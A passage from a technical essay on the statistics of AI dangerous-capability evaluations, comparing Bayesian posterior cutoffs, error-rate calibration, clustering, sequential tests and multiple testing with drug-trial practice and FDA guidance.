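| False alarms at τ no higher than 5% | 9 | 0.95 to 0.97 | Below 0.1% | 60% |
| Misses at θ = 40% no higher than 5% | 4 | 0.20 to 0.36 | 13% | 1.6% |
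| Misses just above τ no higher than 5% | 2 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 61% | 0.05% |

If an evaluator copied the 2.5% false-alarm limit usual in drug trials and kept "not crossed" as the null hypothesis, the test would miss a system well above the threshold three times out of four. The third calibration seems more sensible for a dangerous capability, since it limits misses where they would do real harm and accepts a moderate number of false alarms. It requires the evaluator to choose a value of θ that the test must catch, which is a judgement about risk that can't be derived from the statistics.

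Each calibration gives a range of cutoffs because 20 attempts produce so few distinct posterior probabilities. For the same reason, the textbook shortcut of taking the false-alarm rate to be 1 − c for a cutoff c can fail. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed measurements and a non-informative analysis prior, the false-alarm rate at the threshold equals that of an ordinary frequentist test. In that case the rate is 1 − c, so a cutoff of 0.975 gives 2.5%. With 20 pass/fail attempts and a uniform prior, however, the same cutoff requires 9 successes and gives a false-alarm rate of 4.1%.

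The evaluator can also meet a limit by changing the prior. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial design with repeated analyses whose simulated false-positive rate fell from 0.14 to 0.08 when the designers switched to a prior centred on the expected response rate without the new drug. In a capability test, a sceptical prior also increases misses, which a table of false alarms would not show. With the Beta(1, 9) prior and c at 0.95, the 20-attempt test needs 11 successes. False alarms at τ fall from 4% to 0.4%, but misses at θ = 40% rise from 60% to 87%.

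### Averaging over the systems an evaluator expects to see

The tables so far show error rates for one true value of θ at a time. To find out how many declarations will be wrong overall, the evaluator needs a design prior, which describes how capable the tested systems are likely to be. It can differ from the analysis prior, which is used to compute the posterior for each test. In the next table, the analysis prior is uniform, but the simulated systems are drawn from Beta(1, 9), where only 7.5% of systems are above the 25% threshold.

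| | c = 0.10 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems declared above the threshold | 31% | 1.7% |
| Declarations that are false alarms | 77% | 10% |
| Systems above the threshold that the test misses | 4% | 80% |

With the low cutoff, three out of four declarations are wrong. Some of these false alarms are acceptable in exchange for catching 96% of the dangerous systems. Others occur because the analysis prior differs from the design prior. In this population, a system with 3 successes has about a 5% probability of being above τ, which is below the 10% cutoff. Under the uniform analysis prior, however, the probability is 19%, so the rule declares the threshold crossed. An evaluator who believed the design prior should use it in the analysis too.

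The FDA uses averages of this kind for trials that don't have to meet a fixed false-positive rate. It asks for *Bayesian power*, the probability of meeting the success criterion averaged over a prior, and treats the share of positive conclusions that are correct as another relevant measure. It recommends trying a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones, to see whether the design still performs well when the analysis prior is wrong. It notes that results are generally more sensitive to the analysis prior in small trials. AI tests with long, expensive tasks usually have small samples too.

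### How many attempts a claim of absence needs

A developer that reports that a capability is absent usually means that its rate is very low, for example below 1%. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the system fails every attempt. With a uniform prior and n attempts, the exceedance probability is:

Pr(θ > τ | no successes) = (1 − τ)^(n + 1)

It takes 298 attempts without a success to bring this below 0.05. For other thresholds, the number is close to 3/τ.

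| Threshold τ | Attempts needed with no successes |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

Readers can also use the formula to check a published result. If a system fails all 20 attempts, the result supports a claim that the capability is absent at this confidence level only if the threshold is above 13%. It is accurate to say that the system "showed no ability" in those attempts, but they provide little evidence that its success rate is below 1%.

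With the minimum of 298 attempts, a single success is enough to block the claim that the system's rate is below the threshold. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of at least one success in that many attempts. The evaluator can allow for this by planning a longer test in which one or two successes are acceptable.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of clearing a system at θ = 0.1% | Chance of clearing a system at θ = 0.5% |
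|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 472 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 627 | 97% | 39% |

A system with a true success rate of 0.5% is much harder to clear because it is close to the threshold. The evaluator needs about 2,500 attempts to have a 90% chance of clearing it. Before testing, the evaluator has to decide how many successes to allow, because extending the test after an unwelcome success changes the error rates.

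*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, derives exact frequentist tests for whether the number of successes in n independent trials justifies concluding that the true success rate is below a safety threshold. It also calculates the chance of reaching that conclusion when it is true. A version that checks the results as they arrive needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

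They also applied their methods to published AI evaluations and found that several widely cited ones with negative findings were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract doesn't name these evaluations, so readers can't tell which negative findings to distrust. The result is plausible because, by the numbers above, a claim about a 1% rate requires hundreds of independent attempts.

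*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) looks at rarer harms and a harder comparison. It asks how well a run of harmless answers can show that a harm rate is an acceptable p_s rather than an elevated p_u. The relative probability of seeing no harm in n prompts under the two rates is:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

With an elevated rate of 0.1%, an acceptable rate of 0.05% and 520 harmless answers, Λ is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one only from 50% to about 44%. Cutting the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 20 would take about 6,000 harmless answers. The comparison needs this many because the two rates differ only by a factor of two, which is the difference developers claim when they say they have halved a rare harm.

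### Clustered attempts analysed as independent

These sample sizes assume that attempts are independent. Simulation is most useful when they aren't, because the evaluator can generate correlated attempts and analyse them with a rule that assumes independence.

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 10 randomly chosen tasks, with 10 attempts at each, and treats the results as 100 independent attempts. With τ at 25%, a uniform prior and c at 0.95, the rule requires at least 33 successes to declare the threshold crossed. In every row of the next table, the system's true average success rate is exactly 25%, so every declaration is a false alarm. The rows differ only in how the successes are spread over tasks, summarised by the intraclass correlation, ρ.

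| Share of tasks the system can do | Success rate on those tasks | ρ | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 0 | 4.5% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 0.50 | 23% |
| One third | 75% | 0.67 | 25% |
| One quarter | 100% | 1 | 22% |

A correlation of 0.5, which is realistic for AI agents, raises the false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 23%. Misses also become more common. With c at 0.10, the rule requires 20 successes. If attempts are independent, it misses a system with a true success rate of 37.5% in less than 0.01% of tests. If the system reaches that rate by succeeding at 62.5% of attempts on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, the rule misses it in about 4% of tests.

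Correcting for the design effect solves most of the problem. At ρ = 0.5, the corrected rule requires 42 successes out of 100, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 6%. That rate depends on the evaluator knowing ρ, and ten tasks are too few to estimate it very precisely. An evaluator who plans to estimate ρ with a hierarchical model should include that model in the simulation.

Clustering can cause even larger errors in claims that a capability is absent. Suppose a system can do only 2% of tasks and succeeds in half its attempts at those, for an average success rate of 1%. If the evaluator makes one attempt at each of 300 different tasks, the system will show no successes only 5% of the time. With ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, it will show none 55% of the time, because the test will often contain none of the tasks it can do.

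### Error rates that peak where nobody looked

The false-alarm rate in the clustered example is highest at a correlation of about two thirds, so an evaluator who simulated only correlations of 0 and 1 would have underestimated the maximum. The underestimate is small in this example but can be much larger in other designs.

He and colleagues found that a Bayesian trial's false-positive rate can rise and fall with the death rate in the comparison group, and can peak away from the death rate assumed in planning. They had assumed 33%, so they checked nine death rates from 15% to 50%. The most lenient designs that met the 2.5% false-positive limit at 33% exceeded it elsewhere in that range. The design they selected, with three planned analyses, had a false-positive rate of at most 2.41% across the nine death rates. They recommend this kind of check for every submission to a regulator.

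*BOP2-ENR* (Takeda, Yimer and Kojima, 2026) gives a more serious example, a cancer trial designed for patients with and without a particular biological marker. If the drug works only in patients with the marker, the trial may wrongly conclude that it works in both groups. The probability of this error was close to its maximum when the drug was extremely effective in patients with the marker, rather than at the effect size assumed in planning. A design that keeps to its error limit when the drug works in neither group can exceed that limit nearly fivefold when the drug works in only one.

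An AI test that pools domains could fail in the same way. If a system is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and poor at everything else, its overall score could still be high enough for the evaluator to declare a threshold crossed in domains where it wasn't. Low scores in the weak domains could also hide a crossing in the strong one. A simulation in which every domain has the same success rate would detect neither error, so the nuisance values in step 3 should include success rates that differ widely between domains.

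### What companies report to the FDA and what AI evaluators have published

The FDA's draft guidance treats simulation as part of planning the trial. For trials calibrated to a false-positive rate, the company simulates many trials, some with an ineffective drug and some with an effective one, and adjusts the sample size, prior and success criterion until the error rates are acceptable. The simulations should cover the plausible range of assumptions, such as how variable the outcome is and how often it occurs without treatment. The FDA considers calibration suitable for designs with non-informative priors and for complex adaptive designs, but less suitable where the prior includes evidence from other studies.

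When a company relies on simulation, the FDA asks for a full report with the code, the simulation's design and the results. The company should specify the scenarios beforehand and submit this material at the design stage, so that the FDA can comment before the trial begins. For complex designs, the company should also show how simpler alternatives would have performed. These provisions would transfer easily to capability tests. A developer could publish its code and error tables with its testing plan, and an outside reviewer could then add a scenario the developer had left out.

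It isn't clear that any AI evaluator has published such a simulation for a rule that declares a capability threshold crossed. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't state a cutoff in their recent verdicts, so outsiders couldn't have run one. The noise rule in *Beyond Leaderboards* shows that AI evaluators can do this kind of work, but that rule compares models with each other rather than with a threshold.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) is closer in subject, although it presents a theoretical model and doesn't simulate a particular rule. The model describes each set of tests by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects a given level of danger, and takes the highest level detected as the estimate of how dangerous the system is. Evaluators often use that estimate as a lower bound. Because the estimate is random, the model can be used to calculate its average bias.

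An evaluator can account for under-elicitation in step 4 by simulating results at a lower success rate than the system's real one. Suppose a system could succeed at 40% of attempts with a real attacker's effort, but the evaluator elicits only 30%. In the 20-attempt test, the miss rate then rises from 0.4% to 3.5% with c at 0.10, and from 60% to 89% with c at 0.95.

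## Whether the rule should have to meet a fixed error rate

An evaluator can use simulation to estimate how often a rule will err, but must decide separately whether the rule should have to keep its error rate below a fixed limit. Statisticians who design drug trials have disagreed about such limits for decades. Regulators have usually wanted a limit that holds whatever the drug's true effect is. Some Bayesians reply that a well-founded prior and a cutoff based on how bad each kind of error would be already determine the best decision, so an extra limit can only make it worse. Others ask for good average performance over the range of drugs that companies plausibly test.

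### Error rates and wrong declarations

Part of the disagreement is about which errors to count. The error rate for a given θ does not depend on the mix of systems the evaluator tests, but the share of declarations that are wrong depends on how many of those systems are dangerous.

In the 20-attempt test with a threshold of 25%, a uniform prior and c at 0.10, the evaluator declares the threshold crossed at 3 or more successes. Suppose every system has a true success rate of either 10% or 40%. The test leads to a declaration for 32.3% of the weaker systems and 99.6% of the stronger ones. If half of all systems are the stronger kind, the share of declarations that are correct is:

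(0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.323) ≈ 0.76

If only a tenth are, it is:

(0.1 × 0.996) / (0.1 × 0.996 + 0.9 × 0.323) ≈ 0.26

The false-alarm rate for a 10% system is 32% in both populations. The table also shows the share of undeclared systems that are dangerous, and the same figures for a cutoff of 0.95.

| | Half of systems dangerous | One tenth dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.10: declarations that are correct | 76% | 26% |
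| c = 0.10: undeclared systems that are dangerous | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| c = 0.95: declarations that are correct | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| c = 0.95: undeclared systems that are dangerous | 37% | 6% |

With the higher cutoff, declarations are almost always right, but when half of all systems are dangerous, more than a third of the systems not declared to have crossed the threshold are dangerous too. If the threat is serious, a reader who saw only the share of correct declarations would choose the wrong rule.

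### A guarantee that does not depend on the prior

One argument for a fixed limit on the error rate is that outsiders can check it. A regulator can't verify what a company believes about its drug. But if every ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of being approved, the regulator doesn't need to know how many drugs work or whose prior is right.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, add an argument about incentives, building on earlier work by Bates and colleagues. In their model, a company pays C to run a trial and receives a reward that depends on the results. They look for rules under which no company with an ineffective drug can expect a reward larger than C, whatever strategy it follows. The regulator doesn't need to know how the company values its possible gains, and the guarantee holds even if the company decides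 during the trial when to stop.

For a plain verdict of approve or reject, the condition is simple. If approval is worth V to the company and an ineffective drug has a chance α of approval, then:

α × V ≤ C, so α ≤ C / V

If, to use invented figures, a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, α can be as high as 5%. If approval is worth $10 billion, α can be at most 0.5%. This argument therefore supports a limit that doesn't depend on the prior but varies with each drug's trial cost and approval value.

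Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also assume that the company maximises its profit, but their regulator weighs wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections. The regulator chooses the p-value needed for approval, anticipating how this will affect which companies apply. They tested their model on public drug-approval data.

### The argument that the posterior is enough

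Arjas and Gasbarra (2026) answer the question in their title, *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, with "a definite 'No'". They think regulators should ask how likely an approved drug is to be ineffective, whereas the type I error rate is the probability of approving a drug if it is ineffective.

Under one proposal, regulators would approve the prior and set a tolerance, ε. A drug company could claim success only when the posterior probability that its drug falls short is below ε. An average of numbers below ε is also below ε, so if the prior is right, the share of success claims that are false is below ε. The company wouldn't need to simulate the trial to establish this.

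The same reasoning provides little reassurance about declarations when the cutoff is low. With c at 0.10, it implies only that at least 10% of declarations are correct. It also implies that no more than 10% of undeclared systems are above the threshold, which is the more useful guarantee for a dangerous capability.

In the 20-attempt test, suppose the loss from a miss is 9 times the loss from a false alarm and the uniform prior is right. Declaring at 3 successes then has the lowest expected loss of any rule based on the score, so a limit on the error rate that forces a different rule must raise the expected loss.

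| Added requirement | Successes needed | Expected loss per system, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.153 |
| Misses at θ = 40% no higher than 5% | 3 | 0.153 |
| Misses just above τ no higher than 5% | 2 | 0.165 |
| False alarms at τ no higher than 5% | 9 | 1.62 |

The limit on false alarms multiplies the expected loss by more than ten. A limit on misses adds little or nothing to the expected loss here, because the cost ratio already favours a low cutoff. It adds more when most systems are weak. If true success rates follow the Beta(1, 9) distribution, lowering the required number of successes from 3 to 2 raises the expected loss from about 0.26 to 0.40.

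Arjas and Gasbarra quote an expert who read an early draft, objected that they hadn't shown their method added any value, and asked for error rates for various true effects and a comparison with conventional trials. They replied that computer experiments can't settle a dispute about the foundations of statistics. That is true, but a regulator still wouldn't know how often their method would err if the approved prior were wrong, because their guarantee depends on the same prior as the posterior.

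### Good performance over plausible populations

*On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) describes a compromise called calibrated Bayes. The statistician imagines a long series of different trials, with true effects drawn from a design prior, and calculates the share of positive conclusions that are false and the share of ineffective drugs that receive a positive conclusion. The statistician then adjusts the analysis prior and the cutoff until both shares are acceptably low for every plausible design prior.

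A conventional limit is stricter because it must hold even if every drug in the series has the least favourable effect. Zhou and Ji doubt that such a series is realistic, since real drugs differ in their effects. They prove that the share of false positive conclusions is at most one minus the cutoff if the analysis prior and the statistical model match reality. Arjas and Gasbarra report that performance in Zhou and Ji's simulations worsened as the analysis prior moved away from the true distribution of effects.

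Zhou and Ji regard personal priors and losses as ideal in principle, but recommend using error rates to understand and explain what a particular choice will do. They consider calibrated Bayes most suitable for animal studies and early trials. For large confirmatory trials, they accept that regulators insist on the conventional limit.

An AI evaluator could require that no more than 1% of undeclared systems be dangerous in any plausible population. The 0.10 cutoff meets this standard in the two populations above. But if nine tenths of systems were dangerous, 4.6% of undeclared systems would be dangerous. If half were dangerous but their success rate was 30% instead of 40%, the figure would be 5%. Whether the rule passes therefore depends on which populations count as plausible, and an AI evaluator has far less history to base that choice on than a drug company with decades of past trials.

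### How calibration can cancel the prior

Suppose two evaluators use the 20-attempt test, one with a uniform prior and the other with the more sceptical Beta(1, 9). A regulator tells both to choose a cutoff that keeps the false alarm rate at τ to 5% or less while missing as few dangerous systems as possible. The first can choose 0.95 and the second 0.75. Both then declare the threshold crossed at 9 or more successes, so the second evaluator's extra information changes the reported probability but not the verdict on any possible score.

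Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, show the cancellation algebraically for approximately normal estimates. They treat the prior as if it came from n_a earlier observations. The posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds the null value is then:

Φ( (√n_a × t_a + √n × t) / √(n_a + n) )

Here t is the test statistic from the trial's n observations, t_a is the matching statistic for the prior, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The statistician calibrates the rule by setting the cutoff to the value of this expression when t equals its conventional critical value. The prior's term then cancels from both sides of the comparison, which leaves the ordinary frequentist test.

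The alternative is to calculate the cutoff using a prior with no information, then keep that cutoff when using an informative prior. Mariani and colleagues compared the two methods in simulated trials with analyses after 100, 200 and 300 observations. The table gives results by the final analysis for a prior worth 120 observations, with the odds they reported converted to probabilities. "Power" is the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3.

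| Prior | Cutoff after calibration | Power, calibrated | Power, fixed cutoff of 0.955 | False positives, fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.955 | 81% | 81% | 4.4% |
| Centred on an effect of +0.3 | 0.990 | 81% | 95% | 17% |
| Centred on an effect of −0.3 | 0.71 | 81% | 33% | 0.1% |

Calibrating the cutoff keeps the false positive rate at 4.4% and power at 81%, whichever prior the statistician uses. With a fixed cutoff, an optimistic prior raises power to 95% if the drug works, but raises the false positive rate to 17% if it does nothing. A wrongly pessimistic prior causes the trial to miss two thirds of effective drugs.

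This trade-off extends beyond their method. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) describes a 2020 proof that outside information can't increase power without raising the maximum false-positive rate. The proof applies wherever one conventional test is the most powerful at every true effect, even if the statistician gives less weight to outside data that disagree with the trial. Lee concludes that strict control of the false-positive rate means disregarding all prior information.

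Some of the apparent benefit of outside information may come from a more lenient test. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023) propose a fairer comparison in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*. They relax the test that doesn't use outside data until its false-positive rate matches that of the test that does, then compare the power of the two.

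Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, look for a compromise by linking the permitted rise in false positives to how much the new data conflict with the old. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, respond that error rates under fixed conditions may not suit the aims of an analysis with an informative prior. To address the worry that the assumptions may fail, they suggest changing the statistical model for the data instead.

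### What the FDA draft accepts without calibration

The FDA's draft guidance lets a company skip calibration and interpret the posterior probability directly if the agency agrees. A prior built from outside data must reflect those data accurately and comprehensively, and the company must specify and justify it in the trial protocol. The justification covers the relevance of the outside data, how much the prior influences the result, and whether the trial will collect enough new data. The company should also discuss whether it could run the trial without borrowing outside data.

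The draft notes that it can help to settle the method of borrowing results before anyone on the new trial has seen them. This makes it harder to select only the favourable ones. The draft also describes sceptical priors for cases where related drugs have repeatedly failed, though it says these haven't been standard practice.

A company that reports Bayesian power and the share of correct positive conclusions under several design priors is doing something close to calibrated Bayes. The draft's section on uncalibrated designs sets no minimum for either figure, so the company has to negotiate the standard with the agency. According to *Coping with Information Loss*, the FDA's 2010 guidance on medical devices had already accepted a "reasonable" rise in false positives when the outside information is trustworthy.

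### When the developer chooses the prior

These statisticians were writing about drug trials, so applying their arguments to an AI developer that judges its own model goes beyond their work. The biggest difference is that a drug company gains from a positive conclusion, whereas an AI developer usually gains when nobody declares its model above the threshold. Restraining the developer therefore requires a limit on how often the rule misses a model that is above the threshold.

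A developer can considerably change the test's miss rate through its choice of prior. It could defend Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%, by pointing out that its earlier models nearly always failed such tasks. With c still at 0.10, the 20-attempt test would then require 6 successes instead of 3, and the miss rate for a system with a 40% success rate would rise from 0.4% to 13%. The developer might sincerely believe in this prior, although new models are often more capable than the ones before them. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes the general problem that a regulator can't count on the tested party to truthfully report its prior, which only that party knows.

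A 5% limit on misses at θ = 40% would remove most of the room to raise the requirement through the choice of prior, since no prior could then push it above 4 successes. A developer could still meet the limit on paper by putting too little effort into elicitation.

The incentive argument applies less well to capability tests, which are probably cheap compared with the value of a release. If a test costs $1 million and escaping a declaration is worth $100 million, the condition from Chugg and colleagues allows a miss rate of at most 1%. To meet that limit in the 20-attempt test, the evaluator would have to declare the threshold crossed after a single success, and 64% of harmless systems with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once. A strict limit could also deter developers from testing. A company that abandons the trial of a poor drug can't sell it, but a developer that fears a bad result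 could skip the test and release the model anyway. A strict limit therefore needs a policy that treats untested models as above the threshold.

Arjas and Gasbarra give regulators authority over the prior and the tolerance for claiming success, and the company uses its own prior only to decide when to abandon a trial as futile. Their proposal therefore doesn't support letting an AI developer set its own prior. The AI equivalent would be for an outside body to set the prior and cutoff for deciding that a model needs no further safeguards. The FDA's flexibility likewise depends on the agency's power to refuse a design.

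Some proposals for AI divide responsibility in a similar way. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, some participants suggested that developers supply baseline risk models and external evaluators challenge or extend them with independent information. The report also warns against letting one organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), an authority sets an acceptable failure probability before the developer tests whether its system meets that limit. The worked example is an emergency braking system for cars, where failure is much easier to define than for a capability threshold.

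Calibrated Bayes needs the same separation, because a developer that chose the design priors could leave out populations with many systems slightly above τ, where misses are most common. An outside evaluator could choose the populations instead and also set a maximum miss rate at a stated dangerous value of θ. This limit would change little for a developer that had already set a low cutoff because misses do more harm than false alarms. In the running example, the rule already meets a 5% limit at θ = 40%. With a cutoff of 0.95, it would miss 60% of systems at θ = 40% and fail the check.

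## Repeated tests, several capabilities and successive models

The error rates so far apply to a single test of one capability in one model. Evaluators often check the results before a test is finished, test several capabilities at once, and repeat the tests for each new model. Each of these practices changes how often the rule gives a wrong answer.

### Checking the results before the end

In the 20-attempt test with a threshold of 25%, a uniform prior and a cutoff c of 0.95, the evaluator needs at least 9 successes to declare the threshold crossed. A system with a true success rate of exactly 25% gets 9 or more successes in 4.1% of tests.

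Suppose the evaluator also checks after 10 attempts and stops if the exceedance probability is already above 0.95. Stopping then requires 5 successes, which give a probability of 0.966. A system with a true success rate of 25% reaches that number in 7.81% of tests. In another 1.74%, it has fewer than 5 successes at the halfway point but at least 9 by the end. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 9.6%. Checking after every attempt raises the rate to about 22%, and more than a quarter of those false alarms come from systems that succeed on their first two attempts.

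Zhou and Ji calculated the same effect for a drug trial with up to 1,000 patients and a cutoff of 0.95. For a drug with no effect, the false-positive rate is 5% with one analysis, 13% with five, and 39% with an analysis after every patient.

### Why the posterior stays the same

Five successes in 10 attempts give a probability of 0.966 whether the evaluator planned to stop at 10, meant to continue to 20, or ran out of money. Let t be the point at which the test stops. Zhou and Ji show that if θ affects t only through the recorded results, then:

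p(θ | t, data) = p(θ | data)

The condition fails if the evaluator stops for some other reason that depends on θ. For example, the evaluator may stop because a colleague has just seen the same system break into a real network. The decision to stop is then further evidence about θ, which the posterior omits.

A posterior that isn't adjusted for repeated checks keeps wrong declarations within the rate the cutoff allows only if the prior and the statistical model match reality. If true success rates follow the uniform prior, about 0.2% of declarations are wrong with one check and about 0.8% with two, both far below the 5% that a cutoff of 0.95 allows. But if true rates follow Beta(1, 9) and the evaluator still uses a uniform prior, the second check raises the share of wrong declarations from 10% to 24%. In one set of simulations by Zhou and Ji, with 1,000 analyses per trial, about 5% of positive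 conclusions were false when the prior matched the true spread of drug effects, and 22.5% were false when the prior was much too broad.

The error rate rises with repeated checks even when the prior is perfect, because the rate is calculated for systems with one fixed value of θ. Each check gives a system whose θ is 25% another chance to pass the cutoff by luck, and a declaration ends the test before later failures can lower the probability again. The evaluator still can't guarantee a declaration by continuing to test. If the posterior probability is 0.94, its expected value after the next attempt is also 0.94 under the evaluator's own model. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) presents the opposing view.

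### Stopping early on a reassuring result

For dangerous capabilities, stopping tests early because the system looks harmless is the more worrying shortcut. With c at 0.10, the evaluator clears a system that has 2 or fewer successes in 20 attempts. The evaluator could also clear a system that fails all of its first 10 attempts, since its exceedance probability is then 0.04.

| When the evaluator can clear the system | Misses at θ just above 25% | Misses at θ = 40% |
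|---|---|---|
| After 20 attempts only | 9% | 0.4% |
| After 10 or 20 attempts | 12% | 0.9% |
| After any attempt | 18% | 2.3% |

In the last row, eight consecutive failures are enough to clear a system. Early clearing saves effort, since 35% of tests on a system with a 10% success rate end after 10 attempts. It also slightly lowers that system's false-alarm rate, from 32% to 30%. Stopping a drug trial early for lack of effect involves the same trade-off, with fewer false positives but more effective drugs missed.

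An evaluator can prevent most of the extra misses by requiring stronger evidence for an early clearance. If the limit at the halfway point is 0.02 instead of 0.10, even 10 failures in 10 attempts are not enough to end the test early.

### Stricter cutoffs and sceptical priors

To make early declarations less likely, the evaluator can raise the cutoff at both checks, raise it only at the first, or choose a prior that requires more early successes to reach the cutoff. The last row of the table uses such a prior, Beta(1, 3), which is the uniform prior with two failures added.

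| Rule with checks after 10 and 20 attempts | Successes needed at each check | False alarms at θ = 25% | Misses at θ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.95 at both | 5, then 9 | 9.6% | 50% |
| c = 0.97 at both | 6, then 9 | 5.0% | 57% |
| c = 0.995, then 0.95 | 7, then 9 | 4.2% | 59% |
| c = 0.95 at both, Beta(1, 3) prior | 6, then 9 | 5.0% | 57% |

All three corrections increase misses. That may be acceptable when a false alarm is the worse error, but an evaluator who mainly fears a miss should instead adjust the rule for early clearance.

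Raising both cutoffs to 0.97 gives the same verdicts here as switching to the Beta(1, 3) prior, but Zhou and Ji recommend changing the cutoffs. A prior chosen to suit the schedule of checks no longer expresses what the evaluator knew before the test, and it also changes the reported estimate of θ.

Drug trials have long used *group sequential designs*, which fix in advance how strong the evidence must be at each analysis. Ji writes that suitably calibrated Bayesian rules can match these designs on error rates and power, often with fewer patients on average. Zhou and Ji quantify how similar the two approaches are for a trial with five equally spaced analyses and an overall false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows how many standard errors above zero the estimated effect must be for the trial to stop.

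| Design | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior cutoff 0.983, broad prior | 2.13 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Pocock (conventional) | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Posterior cutoff 0.95, sceptical prior | 2.71 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| O'Brien-Fleming (conventional) | 3.92 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.75 |

With a broad prior, the calibrated Bayesian rule is almost identical to Pocock's. The sceptical prior gives boundaries between those of Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming, because it has the most influence when there are few data. Of the designs compared, O'Brien-Fleming has the highest power but needs the most patients on average.

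The plan for further checks can also affect the best decision, even though it doesn't affect the posterior. Zhou and Ji describe two investigators who have the same promising results from 200 patients and assign the same losses to errors. The one who has planned another analysis at 300 patients should continue, while the one with no further analysis planned before the trial ends at 400 should stop now. Similarly, an AI evaluator has more reason to wait if they can easily run 10 more attempts.

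### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* has no fixed length. The evaluator chooses two values of θ, say a harmless 10% and a dangerous 40%, and after each attempt calculates how much more probable the results are under the second value than under the first. After s successes and f failures, this likelihood ratio is:

Λ = (0.4/0.1)^s × (0.6/0.9)^f = 4^s × (2/3)^f

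Each success multiplies the ratio Λ by 4, and each failure reduces it by a third. For error limits of about 5% on both sides, the evaluator declares the capability present when Λ reaches 19, clears the system when Λ falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues testing. Three successes in a row lead to a declaration, and eight failures in a row clear the system.

This is the exceedance rule with an unusual prior. If the evaluator initially considers rates of 10% and 40% equally likely and rules out all others, a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of 40% gives that rate a posterior probability of 0.95.

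A fixed test needs about 20 attempts to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 40% with 5% error. If the true rate is 10%, Wald's test takes about 13 attempts on average and more than 20 in 17% of cases. If it is 40%, the test takes about 11 on average and more than 20 in 10% of cases. No other sequential test with error rates at least as low needs fewer attempts on average at either rate. The 5% error limits don't apply if the true rate is between the two, such as 25%.

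*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse. In its worked example, the agent should pass 90% of trials and the test should detect a fall to 80%. A fixed-length test takes 109 trials, while the paper reports that a sequential test averages 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so the figure of 34 looks doubtful. Halving the number of trials would still be valuable and is broadly in line with the saving of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for sequential tests of absence.

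The likelihood ratio also limits false alarms when checks are unplanned. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains this using Ville's inequality. If the true rate is 10%, the chance that Λ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks and whatever makes them stop. The posterior under a uniform prior doesn't guarantee such a limit at every value of θ, which is why its false-alarm rate at 25% could reach 22%.

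### Several capabilities at once

Suppose an evaluator runs the 20-attempt test once for each of five capabilities, with c at 0.95. If each one is exactly at its threshold and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.041)^5 ≈ 0.19

Adding the check after 10 attempts raises the chance of at least one unnecessary declaration to 39%. Whether this combined rate matters depends on what a declaration triggers. If each capability has its own safeguards, an unnecessary declaration about one has the same consequences however many others the evaluator tests. If any single declaration delays the whole release, the developer has reason to care about the combined rate.

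Even when each capability is cleared separately, the probability that at least one is above its threshold can exceed the cutoff. With c at 0.10, a capability with 2 successes in 20 attempts is cleared because its exceedance probability is 0.07. If all five capabilities have that result and the evaluator's uncertainty about each is independent, the probability that at least one is above its threshold is 32%. An evaluator who wants to claim that the model is safe overall should compute that joint probability instead of reporting five separate clearances.

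The simplest way to limit false alarms is to require more evidence for every capability. Raising the requirement from 9 successes to 11 cuts the chance of at least one false alarm across the five capabilities from 19% to 2%, but the test then misses 87% of systems with a 40% success rate.

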